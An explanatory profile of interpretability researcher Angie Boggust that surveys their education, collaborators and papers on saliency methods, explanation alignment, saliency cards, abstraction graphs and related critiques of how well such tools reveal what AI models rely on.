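# Angie Boggust: career and research on tools for interpreting AI models

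## Education, research career and present role

Angie Boggust is a computer scientist who builds tools that help people check whether an AI model reasons the way they expect it to. Boggust studied at MIT from their undergraduate degree through their PhD, which they defended in 2026, advised by Arvind Satyanarayan. Satyanarayan's research group, the MIT Visualization Group, now lists Boggust as a research scientist in Apple's AI and machine learning organization. Most of Boggust's papers combine machine learning with human-computer interaction, the study of how people use and understand computers.

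### Interpretability and "human-AI alignment"

Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing out the rules it follows. An automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's outputs are right often enough, but nobody can simply read the model's reasons off those numbers. Researchers in interpretability try to find out and explain how a model reaches its outputs.

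Several of Boggust's papers start from saliency methods, a family of interpretability techniques that score how much each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, mattered to a single output. If a model correctly labels a photograph "wolf" but the high scores fall on the snow behind the animal, the model may well be detecting snow, and someone who checked only its accuracy on snowy photographs would not find out. This problem is easy to spot in one photograph, but spotting it across thousands takes better tools, which is roughly what Boggust works on.

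Boggust calls the goal "human-AI alignment". In AI safety, alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. Boggust uses the term more narrowly, to mean how far a model's reasoning or concepts agree with people's. A model could agree with dermatologists about what a dangerous mole looks like and still be unsafe in other ways. In a 2024 profile for CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, Boggust described two tasks. The first is designing systems that reveal a model's representations, which are its internal encodings of inputs, and the second is finding ways to shift those representations toward what people expect. Boggust's published work is mostly on the first.

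### Early work on speech and video

Boggust earned a bachelor's degree and a Master of Engineering in computer science at MIT, where they worked with Jim Glass in the Spoken Language Systems Group. The research had little to do with explaining models and focused on teaching computers to connect spoken words with the things they refer to, without needing people to write captions first.

In *Grounding Spoken Words in Unlabeled Video*, Boggust, Audhkhasi and colleagues (2019) trained models to connect sound and picture in cooking shows, where the cook tends to talk about what is on the counter, though not always when the camera shows it. They compared two ways of choosing matched segments of sound and picture for training. One sampled segments evenly from the whole video, and the other used off-the-shelf speech and image recognizers to find promising moments. The models trained on evenly sampled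 segments learned some connection between sound and picture, and the guided ones learned considerably more. The team called the models preliminary.

The master's thesis, which Glass and David Harwath advised, did without the annotation. In *Unsupervised audio-visual learning in the wild*, Boggust (2020) first applied DAVEnet, an existing network of Harwath's, to frames and audio from more than 3,000 cooking videos. Boggust then introduced a version that learns from raw video and trained it on 1.2 million instructional clips from YouTube. Both versions learn a joint embedding space, which represents each sound and image as a list of numbers and places related items close together. Boggust also examined the trained models and found that they had learned recognizable concepts such as "oil", "onion" and "fry".

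A larger paper followed within weeks, with Glass, Harwath and a team from IBM Research among the authors, and with Boggust and Andrew Rouditchenko as equal first contributors. The 2019 system had matched speech to single still frames. Rouditchenko, Boggust and colleagues (2020), in *AVLnet*, trained on whole clips. Image- and action-recognition networks turn the pictures into 4,096 numbers, and a separate network turns the sound into 1,024. A further layer maps both into the shared space. Training is then a matching game: given the sound of one clip, pick out its picture from among the pictures of other clips, and the reverse. For a batch of *B* clips, with *x<sub>i</sub>* standing for the sound of clip *i* and *y<sub>i</sub>* for its picture, the model minimizes

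$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i-\delta}}{e^{x_i\cdot y_i-\delta}+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{x_i\cdot y_j}}$$

plus the same expression with sound and picture swapped. The product of *x<sub>i</sub>* and *y<sub>i</sub>* is large when the two lists of numbers point the same way, so the loss falls as true pairs outscore mismatched ones. The margin δ handicaps the true pair, which therefore has to win by a clear gap.

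The team cut the training videos into clips at random. This worked about as well as cutting them at sentence boundaries found by a speech recognizer, which matters because, by the team's count, speech recognition covered less than 2% of the world's spoken languages. After further training on 400,000 images with spoken descriptions, AVLnet set the state of the art at the time for finding images from their descriptions and vice versa. AVLnet did depend indirectly on annotation, because its visual networks, unlike its speech network, had already been trained by other researchers on ImageNet and Kinetics, two collections labeled by people.

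Boggust remained involved in this research for a while. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists them as a co-author, again with Glass and Harwath, on a 2021 paper about learning from unlabeled videos.

### The PhD and its collaborators

Boggust tested whether a network had learned "onion" as part of the master's thesis, and checking what models have learned became the main subject of the PhD. Satyanarayan came to this subject from data visualization. His recurring concern in MIT News' *A human-centered approach to data visualization* is agency, meaning whether people can still interpret things for themselves when software does part of the work. He co-wrote nearly all of Boggust's doctoral papers. The first, *Embedding Comparator* (2022), also co-written with Brandon Carter, presents a tool for comparing how two models arrange the same items.

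Hendrik Strobelt of IBM Research, with whom Boggust interned, is Boggust's most frequent collaborator outside MIT. Strobelt, Boggust, Satyanarayan and Benjamin Hoover co-wrote *Shared Interest* (2022), a way to compare the evidence a model used with the evidence a person would use. Strobelt also co-wrote *Saliency Cards* (2023), a framework for describing and comparing saliency methods, and *LeGrad* (2025), an explanation method for a widely used kind of image model. On GitHub, Hoover lists affiliations with IBM's Visual AI Lab and Georgia Tech and describes a mix of visualization research and software building.

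Two of Boggust's collaborators came from the Visualization Group. Harini Suresh, now on the computer science faculty at Brown, shared first authorship of *Saliency Cards* with her. Hyemin (Helen) Bang, then a master's student, led *Explanation Alignment* (2024), a paper on measuring at scale whether a model's reasoning is correct. In 2025, Boggust, Bang and colleagues published *Abstraction Alignment*, which compares how a model relates concepts with how people do.

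Boggust worked with Fred Hohman during internships at Apple. Hohman and three colleagues there, Yannick Assogba, Donghao Ren and Dominik Moritz, co-wrote *Compress and Compare* (2024) with Boggust. It presents a tool for engineers who shrink models and need to know what was lost in the process. Boggust, the same four researchers and Satyanarayan presented *Semantic Regexes* at a machine learning conference in 2026. That paper introduces a structured language for describing what the parts of a language model respond to.

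### Chart captions and image generators

Two papers from 2023 differ somewhat from Boggust's others. The first, *VisText* (Tang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2023), to which Boggust and Benny Tang contributed equally, is about writing captions for charts, which readers with visual disabilities often depend on. The team assembled 12,441 pairs of charts and captions. A program wrote the part of each caption that covers the title and axes, and paid volunteers described the statistics and trends. Each chart comes as an image, a data table and a scene graph, which is a text outline of everything drawn on the chart. Language models trained on scene graphs did as well as those trained on tables. This is useful because publishers rarely release the table, but software can recover a scene graph from most charts on the web. Models that saw only the image scored 0.07, against 0.32, on BLEU, a standard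 measure of overlap with a reference text. When the team checked one model's captions by hand, only about half the statements were factually accurate, and 23% tied a trend to the wrong bar or date. The team therefore recommended putting such models inside chart-making software, where the chart's author can correct the draft. Satyanarayan has since pointed out that even an accurate caption doesn't help a blind reader who has a different question about the data.

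The other paper, *DiffusionWorldViewer* (De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2023), deals with image generators. It uses "worldview" to mean a model's training data and the associations the model learned from it. The tool shows part of this worldview. A user types a prompt, Stable Diffusion generates images, and a second model estimates the gender, race and age of the people in them. The tool charts the results. The user can then ask for a different mix, such as equal shares or the proportions in the US census, and the tool steers the generator toward it without retraining. This is the clearest example in Boggust's work of the second job, shifting a model toward what people expect.

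Eighteen people from ten countries tried the tool. Eleven of them found that the pictures did not fit the non-Western setting they had in mind. The charts and controls cover only gender, race and age, because the available classifiers could not recognize geography or culture, so the tool had no direct control for the most common complaint. The categories are also coarse (two genders, seven races), and the team acknowledged that any such sorting is reductive. Each chart uses five images, which is very little evidence for inferring a worldview.

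### Workshops and talks

Boggust has helped run VISxAI, a yearly workshop on explaining AI through visualization, since at least 2023. The workshop is part of the visualization conference IEEE VIS. Its main submissions are "explainables", interactive articles that explain a machine learning idea. Authors may attach a conventional paper, but reviewers are free to ignore it. Boggust, Hohman and Alex Bäuerle organized the *7th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2024), where the entries included an illustrated guide to the protein-folding model AlphaFold and a beginner's introduction to images that fool classifiers. Strobelt sat on the steering committee. Boggust was again a session chair at the 2025 workshop, and IEEE VIS lists Boggust among six organizers for 2026, still affiliated with MIT.

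Boggust's closest public involvement in the AI safety debate was a panel in August 2024 at NEMI, a New England workshop on mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to understand a model's internal mechanisms piece by piece). The panel discussed how this research can help keep AI safe and beneficial. The other panelists were David Krueger and Hadas Orgad, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark moderated.

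### Fellowships, thesis and the move to Apple

MIT's John W. Jarve (1978) Fellowship supported part of Boggust's doctoral research. In 2024, Apple named Boggust one of 21 Apple Scholars in AI/ML, in the category of human-centered AI (Apple, 2024). Apple's fellowship helps fund the PhD and provides internship opportunities and a mentor who is an Apple researcher. Boggust lists best paper honorable mentions for *Shared Interest* at CHI 2022, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and for *Embedding Comparator* at IUI 2022, a conference on intelligent interfaces. *VisText* received an outstanding paper award at ACL 2023, a major conference on language technology.

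Boggust spent the summer of 2025 at Apple with Hohman, Assogba, Ren and Moritz, then looked for faculty and research positions. On 14 May 2026 the MIT Visualization Group announced that Boggust had defended their thesis, "Reconciling AI Representations and User Mental Models". In this field, a mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do next. Boggust returned as a research scientist to the company where they had interned and held a fellowship.

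## Checking what evidence a model relies on

Saliency methods produce a separate map for every image, so a large collection has too many to check by eye. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) proposed scoring each map by comparing it with a ground-truth annotation, a person's marking of the input features that should matter, such as the outline of a skin lesion. Users can then sort the images by score to find those where the model seems to rely on the wrong evidence.

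### Three scores and eight patterns

The comparison needs two sets. *G* holds the input features that a person marked, and *S* holds the ones that the saliency method scored highly. Most saliency methods give every pixel a number, so the user has to choose a cutoff, such as one standard deviation above the image's average. The three scores are intersection over union (IoU), ground truth coverage (GTC) and saliency coverage (SC):

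$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|G\cup S|}\qquad \text{GTC}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|G|}\qquad \text{SC}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|S|}$$

Suppose a person outlines a dog that covers 100 pixels, the saliency method picks out 50 pixels, and 40 of those fall on the dog. The two sets together cover 110 pixels, so IoU is 40/110, or 0.36. Ground truth coverage is 40/100, or 0.40, and saliency coverage is 40/50, or 0.80. Most of the model's evidence lies on the dog, but it covers less than half of the animal, perhaps the face.

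Also accounting for whether the prediction was correct gives eight patterns. The team found them by sorting through photographs and beer reviews, then checked that the patterns also appeared with other datasets and models.

| Overlap | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High SC, low GTC | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| High GTC, low SC | Context dependent | Context confusion |
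| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

The invented dog is a sufficient subset if the model labeled it correctly. The team's example is a tractor that the model recognized mainly from a tire. That may be fine, or the model may fail on a tractor whose tires aren't in the picture. In sufficient context, the model gets the right answer from evidence outside the annotation. For instance, it labeled a snowmobile correctly because of a helmet. In a distractor, the model gets the wrong answer from evidence outside the annotation. It answered "church" for a photograph labeled "moped" that had a church in the background. Since the photograph shows both, the label is arguably at fault. Confusers can also reveal bad labels. In one, the model used the right pixels and answered "motor scooter" for another photograph labeled "moped".

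The boundaries are loose because "high" and "low" have no fixed values, and the user sets them by looking at the spread of scores. The definitions also overlap, because IoU cannot exceed the lower of the two coverages. Any sufficient subset therefore has a low IoU and, strictly by the definitions, also counts as sufficient context.

### Two people try it

For the first case study, the team trained a melanoma classifier to a balanced accuracy of 0.822 (the average of its accuracies on malignant and benign lesions). They then spent 30 minutes reviewing its patterns with a dermatologist. The saliency method was LIME, which fits a simple, readable model to the classifier's behavior around one image.

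The dermatologist's first impression was good ("obviously it does a pretty good job"). In some images the model relied on the surrounding skin as well as the lesion. The dermatologist found these especially interesting, because cancerous cells can extend past the visible edge, and wondered whether the model was detecting changes that doctors miss. But in some of the sufficient context images, the model had called a lesion benign because of artifacts that appeared only in the dataset's benign images. In a clinic, the same artifact could appear next to a melanoma. The dermatologist could tolerate a few such cases, but said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many there were.

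The study involved one dermatologist and one briefly trained model. The dermatologist had no comparison session of browsing images at random, so it is hard to say how much the sorting helped. The scores could be used to find images where the evidence lay outside the lesion, but telling the interesting ones from the alarming ones required knowledge of skin cancer.

The participant in the second session, which lasted 45 minutes, was a researcher who had helped develop Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), a saliency method that looks for a minimal set of words from which the model can still make a confident prediction. They had originally tested SIS on beer reviews by skimming an unsorted file. The models predicted how highly a reviewer rated the beer's appearance, and annotators had marked the sentences about appearance. With the reviews grouped by pattern, the researcher quickly saw that the word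 "beautiful" was enough for a correct prediction, although it is general praise and need not refer to appearance. They also found reviews with incomplete or incorrect annotations, which they had not noticed in the original analysis. Such annotation errors can also cause low scores.

A third demonstration needed no ready-made annotations. The user brushes over part of a photograph, and the tool lists the classes whose salient pixels best match the brushed area. Brushing a dog's snout brought up dog breeds, while a hand brought up "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar", which suggests that the model may associate those objects with the hands that often hold or press them.

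### From single images to whole models

Shared Interest helps a person judge a model, but it doesn't give the model an overall score. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2024) averages scores like Shared Interest's over a whole dataset to give developers one number to report next to accuracy. It uses IoU and a cruder score called the Pointing Game, which is 1 if the single most salient pixel lies inside the annotation and 0 otherwise.

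Their cleanest test used images of handwritten digits with a small colored square in the corner. One model was trained on images in which each digit had its own color (red for zeros, orange for ones), and the other on images with random colors. When the test images used the same color coding, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 99.6% and 98.1%. But the most salient pixel fell on the digit in only 4.8% of images for the first model, compared with 69.9% for the second. When the team randomized the colors, the first model's accuracy dropped to 46.1%, so the 4.8% score had correctly indicated a fault in the model.

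They also trained a smile detector on photographs in which smiling mostly went with black hair. It was 93.6% accurate, but its most salient pixel never fell on the mouth. For a detector trained on balanced photographs, that pixel still fell on the mouth only 26.3% of the time, perhaps because cheeks and eyes also show a smile. A developer who had only the balanced detector might well have worried about it needlessly.

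The number is more useful for comparing models. Three smile detectors trained on the same balanced photographs were all 92% or 93% accurate. In one, the most salient pixel fell on the mouth in 84% of images. In another, it almost never fell on the mouth, and it fell on the nose in 54% of images. This difference matters if the detector will be used on people wearing masks.

The team then scored 195 models trained on ImageNet's labeled photographs. High accuracy did not guarantee high alignment, or vice versa. Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) had similarly found, in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*, that a language model's accuracy did not predict its agreement with human explanations. Alignment also did not predict how well the image models adapted to a new task, but Bang and colleagues tried only one such task, with small and simple images, so the question is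 still open.

### Objections and an outside test

All these scores need annotations, which real-world data rarely has. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues argued that understanding a model is important enough to justify collecting them, from a few images for general research up to a whole dataset before a critical deployment. Bang and colleagues suggested having segmentation software outline the objects. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) tests a substitute that takes even less work, the model's own attention maps, and finds it promising, although this partly measures the model against itself.

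An annotation may also misrepresent how people decide. People can recognize a dog without seeing all of it, and they may recognize a round black object as a hockey puck only because of the rink around it. If the annotation covers just the puck, a model that uses the rink gets a low score even though people use the rink too. The *Shared Interest* team acknowledged this and expected the scores to become more precise as annotations become richer.

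Finally, a wrong saliency map gives a wrong score. The team pointed out that Shared Interest works with any saliency method and will improve as the methods do, but this doesn't help someone who has to pick a method now. The choice affects scores even among reasonable methods. In an appendix, the team advised against comparing scores across methods or cutoffs, because methods that highlight solid regions often score higher than methods that highlight scattered pixels.

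Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023), in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, showed how much this can matter. They took 100 photographs on which people had marked the important areas, and scored four models with two saliency methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI. Two of the models were convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, and two were attention-based. These are the average IoU scores:

| Model | Type | XRAI | Grad-CAM |
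|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Attention-based | 0.079 | 0.264 |
| CaiT | Attention-based | 0.082 | 0.101 |
| ResNet | Convolutional | 0.197 | 0.216 |
| EfficientNet | Convolutional | 0.221 | 0.189 |

Swin ranked last in similarity to people under XRAI and first under Grad-CAM. Morrison and colleagues summarized the result as a reversal, with convolutional networks closer to people under XRAI and attention-based ones closer under Grad-CAM. Their figures don't fully fit that summary, because CaiT, which is attention-based, came last under Grad-CAM. They called the work preliminary, but it shows that a ranking of models by "human alignment" may depend largely on the saliency method.

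### Choosing a saliency method

For *Saliency Cards* (2023), Boggust, Suresh and colleagues interviewed nine people about how they choose saliency methods. Eight had used these methods before, and they had mostly picked whatever was popular or easy to set up. The ninth, a radiologist, had not used them. The team proposed giving each method a card, a standard sheet that describes how it works and how it has performed in tests.

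To decide what belongs on the card, they reviewed 25 papers that introduced saliency methods and 33 evaluations, and arrived at ten attributes in three groups. The methodology group covers whether the method gives the same map every time, how much the map depends on the user's settings, whether the method needs access to the model's internals, how much computing it takes, and how easy its output is to explain. The sensitivity group covers whether the map responds properly to changes in the input, in the model, and in the label the user asks about. The perceptibility group covers how few unnecessary features the map highlights (minimality) and whether what viewers notice in the map matches the actual scores.

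The X-ray example shows why settings belong on the card. A method called integrated gradients compares the input *x* with a "baseline" input *x′* that is supposed to contain no information. It moves gradually from one to the other and averages the model's sensitivity to each pixel along the way:

$$\text{score}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\times \text{average gradient for pixel } i$$

A common baseline is an all-black image. The first factor is then zero for any black pixel, so the pixel scores zero however the model uses it. On an X-ray, black pixels can indicate a fracture, and the map would mark the fracture as unimportant even if the model based its diagnosis on it. This example is hypothetical, but the radiologist worried that a software vendor might leave such a setting wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) continues the idea of documenting these choices with a reporting checklist that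 includes the baseline.

People also differed on how minimal a map should be. A computational biologist working with long protein sequences needed a minimal map, because colleagues would otherwise have to check hundreds of highlighted amino acids. A developer of saliency methods wanted a map showing every feature that affected the output, since a minimal one might leave out a spurious cue. The radiologist was used to noisy images and did not expect a minimal map.

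### Does every method have to be faithful?

Based on conflicts like these, *Saliency Cards* concludes that no saliency method is ideal for every user and task. Every map simplifies the model, and what it can leave out depends on the task. The paper extends this reasoning to faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. It calls faithfulness "too broad" a goal and splits it into narrower attributes that users can rank.

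Other researchers treat faithfulness as a basic requirement. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished it from plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people, and called confusing the two "dangerous". A map that highlights the lesion will reassure a dermatologist whether or not the model used the lesion. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) applies the point to scores based on overlap with annotations. The annotations come from human knowledge and are independent of the model, so agreement with them doesn't establish how the model works.

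The interviews give little reason to drop the requirement that a map be sensitive to changes in the model. Of the eight people who ranked this sensitivity, six called it essential. The one who called it unimportant, the computational biologist, also doubted that existing tests measure it properly. Two people dismissed sensitivity to changes in the input because they worked in controlled settings where it mattered less. The disagreement over minimality, though, is about which faithful map to show. There may well be a minimum standard even if there is no best method, because a map that would look the same with a different model can't explain either model to anyone.

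Overlap with annotations can't show whether a method meets that standard. If the highlighted pixels miss the lesion, the model may have ignored the lesion, or it may have used the lesion and the saliency method failed to show it. The first conclusion requires trusting the method, and the second requires already knowing that the model uses the lesion. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues say that annotation tests should judge a method only where this is known. The researcher in the beer-review session took high saliency coverage as a good sign for SIS, reasoning that a good model would use the right words, but the same session showed that the model had partly learned to respond to general praise.

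One solution is to add the evidence deliberately, as Bang and colleagues did with the colored squares. The experimenter then knows what the model learned and can check whether the map shows it.

### Where saliency methods stand in 2026

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained three groups of models on photographs of cats and dogs, some with an added watermark. The watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats for the first group, on half of each for the second, and on none for the third. The first group learned to use the watermark. Its performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, when the watermark no longer helped tell cats from dogs.

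The watermark stood out in the saliency maps for all three groups, although it should have stood out mainly in the first group's if the maps showed what a model had learned. The five methods typically gave the watermarked area about twice the image's average importance, even for models trained without watermarks. Whether the watermark had been informative or random during training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in its importance. An edge-detection filter, which uses no model, produced similar maps. Annotation scores have the same problem, because lesions tend to stand out and a method that highlights whatever stands out will agree with a doctor's outline.

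Clark and colleagues tested five methods on one type of network, and did not test Grad-CAM or LIME. Saliency methods have done better in other tests with planted evidence. In the digit experiment, both models were given images with colored squares. The most salient pixel fell on the square in 93.7% of images for the model that relied on color and in none for the other. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a similar test with a marker in the corner of the image. The model trained with the marker scored 98% when it was present and 63% when it was missing. On marked images, the peak of the map landed in that corner 96% of the time with a basic saliency method and 100% with Grad-CAM. The peak rarely landed there for a model trained without the marker.

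These shortcuts seem to have been stronger than the watermark, because accuracy fell further without them. Saliency methods may expose a model that depends almost entirely on one cue but struggle when the cue merely helps. That would explain why the results differ, but it is a guess. Clark and colleagues left the relative effects of a cue's visibility and usefulness to future work.

A missing cue can also cause errors. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model learned to identify sheep by a patch added to the training images, then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A map of the test image can't highlight a patch that isn't there, so the paper traces the error back to the training images. The textbook's results are a partial exception, because Grad-CAM still peaked in the empty corner on 92% of unmarked images. But a viewer would have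 to guess why an empty corner was highlighted.

Researchers still use both the maps and the overlap scores. *Attention IoU* (2025) introduces a version of IoU that uses the raw map, so it needs no arbitrary cutoff. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) scores maps by the share of their total importance that falls inside areas experts marked, which is similar to saliency coverage. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes software that groups similar maps to find unusual ones. A person then has to decide whether the model is at fault.

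Barez, Wu and colleagues, in their November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, judged saliency methods useful for triage, debugging and initial audits, but insufficient on their own to explain a model's internal computation. By that standard, the melanoma session was a reasonable first audit. Confirming its findings would require a further test, such as editing the artifacts out of the images and checking whether the diagnoses change.

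## Comparing a model with human categories and with other models

Shared Interest compares the parts of an image that a model uses as evidence with the parts that people use. It doesn't show how the model relates concepts to each other, and a model can learn the right concepts but relate them wrongly. In the 2024 draft of *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust and colleagues imagined a model that has seen only photographs of cooked crabs. It may learn to recognize a crab but treat crabs as a kind of food, and then fail when shown a crab at the beach.

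A researcher could already look for such mistakes by comparing a model's concepts, one at a time, with the hierarchy in their own head, but this is slow, and in a field like medicine it takes a specialist. In the version presented at CHI 2025, Boggust and colleagues proposed writing the hierarchy down and having software make the comparison.

### The abstraction graph and its three measures

The written hierarchy is an abstraction graph, in which each node is a concept and each link runs from a specific concept to a broader one, such as from oak to tree. Many fields already have one. For example, biologists classify species, and the dictionary database WordNet links English words to more general ones.

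The user matches each of the model's possible outputs to a node. The software then runs the model on an image or sentence, assigns each output's probability to the matching node, and gives every broader concept the sum of the probabilities below it. The value for "flower", for example, is the model's total confidence that the picture shows an orchid, a poppy, a rose, a sunflower or a tulip.

Suppose a classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Entropy measures how unsure it is:

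$$H=-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one option, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Here it is 0.95 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), whatever the three classes are. One level up, the classes make a large difference:

| The three classes | Entropy between classes | Entropy one level up |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of tree | 0.95 | 0 |
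| Shark (0.6), whale (0.2), dolphin (0.2) | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Members of three unrelated groups | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the first case, the model identifies a tree with confidence and is uncertain only about the species. In the last, it is highly uncertain about what the image shows, or it has learned a connection that people wouldn't make. The middle case assumes a hierarchy that groups sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals.

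The first of the paper's three measures, abstraction match, is this drop in entropy, averaged over a set *D* of images or sentences:

$$M=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\left(H_i^{\text{specific}}-H_i^{\text{general}}\right)$$

Subgraph preference is the share of cases in which the highest value in one region of the graph exceeds the highest value in another. A researcher could use it to measure how often a model gives some word more specific than "journalist" a higher value than every more general word.

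Concept co-confusion takes two concepts, *a* and *b*, and measures how evenly the model splits its probability between them:

$$C(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i H(v_{ia},v_{ib})}{\sum_i H(0.5,0.5)}$$

For a single image, a pair of concepts with values of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.97, while a pair with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.47. Applied as written, the formula also gives 0.46 to a pair with values of 0.2 and 0, even though the model assigned nothing to the second concept. A high score is therefore better treated as a reason to look at the examples, which the team's interface lists next to each pair.

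### An image classifier's mistakes

The team first tried the method on ResNet20, a small image classifier, which they trained on CIFAR-100. The dataset contains photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in 100 classes, which its creators sorted into 20 groups of five. The classes, the groups and the root make 121 concepts. The classifier was right 67.7% of the time.

The classifier was confident of one class or one group in nearly half of its decisions. Those decisions accounted for only 18% of its mistakes, so most were not near misses. In half of all its mistakes, the classifier had spread its probability over at least four separate concepts.

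The model did seem to have learned some of the groups. On images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, 74% of its uncertainty, measured as entropy, disappeared one level up, where those classes merge into "people". Merging classes can never raise entropy, so even a model that knew nothing could show a drop. If it gave all 100 classes the same probability, its entropy would fall from 4.61 to 3.00 nats, a drop of 35%, well below the figure for people.

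Other groups, such as "medium mammals" and "vehicles 2", accounted for little of the uncertainty. The result for "vehicles 2" reflects the dataset more than the model. Because every group had to have exactly five members, CIFAR-100 has two groups of vehicles with no meaningful difference between them. Boggust and colleagues suspected that the model sorts partly by appearance, because for one image it was uncertain between groups that included elephants and mushrooms, which are both gray. This is a guess from examples, and recoloring the images would be one way to test it.

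### Specific and general answers from language models

A language model asked for Claude Monet's profession could answer "painter", "artist" or "worker". "Painter" is the most useful answer if the model knows it, and "artist" is better than a wrong guess like "photographer". Researchers test for this with benchmarks that typically offer a few correct answers at two to four levels of specificity. One of these, S-TEST, has one specific and one general answer per question. The team matched its answers to WordNet, which expanded the comparison for questions about occupations from two concepts to more than 1,500, on nine levels.

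Three experts explored the results, two of whom specialize in testing models' specificity. In one example, the model had to name the profession of someone called Push Button, and it said "photographer" when the right answer was "composer". The benchmark would have just marked this wrong, but the graph showed that all the model's probability was on kinds of artist, so it had the right general idea. One expert suggested improving the answers by having the model give the most specific concept that passes a set level of confidence, which here would have been "artist".

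The experts also found that the model often split its probability between "lawyer" and "painter", which surprised the expert who had searched for unrelated pairs. The model gave "professional" some probability in all 4,994 cases, perhaps because the training text often describes people as "a professional".

The team then compared five models numerically. The older test asks how often a model prefers the benchmark's specific answer to its general one. The new test compares the specific answer and everything below it in WordNet with everything above it. These are the percentages of cases in which the specific side won, for two of the models:

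| Task | BERT-large, old test | BERT-large, new test | GPT-2, old test | GPT-2, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 72% | 82% | 57% | 52% |
| Location | 42% | 97% | 48% | 45% |
| Birthplace | 57% | 99.7% | 60% | 98% |

Boggust and colleagues concluded that language models strongly prefer specific answers and that the older test had hidden this. Their results support a strong preference in the four BERT and RoBERTa models, but GPT-2 showed one only on birthplaces. The test also depends on which words WordNet lists. It takes the most probable word on each side, so an extra plausible word can raise that side's score but can't lower it. WordNet's coverage of places is patchy, and includes Patagonia but not the Chilean town of Coyhaique.

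The models did worse in a third comparison, which compared every correct answer, at any level, with every wrong answer of the same kind. The correct answers did better in at most 27% of cases for any model and task, and in fewer than 1% for one BERT model on occupations. All five models date from 2018 or 2019, so the numbers are more useful for demonstrating the method than for judging current systems.

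### Auditing a medical dataset

The third study examined a dataset, MIMIC-III, without using a model. MIMIC-III is a collection of hospital records that researchers use to train software for medical coding, which is labeling a patient's notes with standard codes for diseases and procedures. The codes come from ICD-9, the ninth revision of the World Health Organization's disease classification. The team placed the codes from 3,372 sets of notes on the ICD-9 hierarchy, which has 21,116 concepts on seven levels, and counted each code toward the broader categories above it. They then used concept co-confusion to find which codes tend to appear together.

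Two professional coders and two people who oversee the use of ICD at national health organizations looked for anything that didn't fit their experience. Much of what they saw did fit. Hypertension often appeared with endocrine and metabolic diseases, and one coder explained that "patients with diabetes end up with hypertension". But the records had many codes for heart disease and very few for pregnancy and childbirth. That is plausible for a large hospital, but a model trained on these records might do badly in a maternity clinic.

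The experts were more worried by how often "other" and "unspecified" codes appeared together. A good coder asks the doctor for details, partly because insurers want them, and one participant called using so many unspecified codes "a no, no". A model trained on these records could learn to use them just as often.

The WHO had already addressed this weakness by making the next revision, ICD-10, more specific. The experts therefore rediscovered a known problem, which is a reasonable check on the method. The team interviewed seven experts across the language and medical studies, for 30 to 60 minutes each. It didn't compare the method with others, so the study doesn't show that the experts found the problem faster or more reliably than they would have by other means.

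### Who decides which hierarchy is right?

In the medical study, the experts used the hierarchy to look for problems in the data and found problems in the hierarchy too. Using a hierarchy to examine a model can also reveal problems in the hierarchy. For one CIFAR-100 image, the classifier divided its probability among shark, whale and dolphin. This is partly a mistake under the dataset's biological grouping, because a shark is a fish. Most people would find the mistake understandable, since all three are large gray sea animals, and gills and blowholes are hard to see in an image 32 pixels wide.

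Boggust and colleagues answered that it depends on the purpose. Someone who needs the biological distinction should train the model on better images or add other information about the animals. Someone who cares only about appearance can group the three animals together in a new graph. With the new graph, the model's entropy on this image falls to zero one level up, although the model hasn't changed.

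This flexibility is sensible, but a developer who redraws the graph whenever it doesn't match the model will raise the alignment score without learning anything about the model. Developers can avoid this by settling on the purpose, and therefore the graph, before looking at the results. If the graph changes afterward, they should test the new one on fresh data.

The team also acknowledged that doctors with different training organize diseases differently, so a model can agree with the WHO and disagree with a particular clinician. Formal hierarchies favor knowledge that is easy to write down, and may reinforce the view of whoever had the authority to write it. They also draw sharper boundaries than people do. In the paper's example, a hierarchy puts both schnauzers and wolves under "dog", though people see a schnauzer as a much better example of a dog. The team suggested giving links different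 strengths or letting users build their own graphs.

### Does confusion show how a model organizes concepts?

Even with the right hierarchy, the method depends on the assumption that what a model confuses shows how it organizes concepts. If a model has learned what fruit is, it should confuse apples with other fruit more often than with motorcycles over many images.

A model can be unsure because it had too few examples to learn from or because the image is ambiguous. Boggust and colleagues argued that the reason doesn't matter for their purpose, because in either case the uncertainty reflects where the model's boundaries lie and how it will behave in future. They limited the claim to large numbers of decisions, since a single photograph may confuse the model just by containing two objects.

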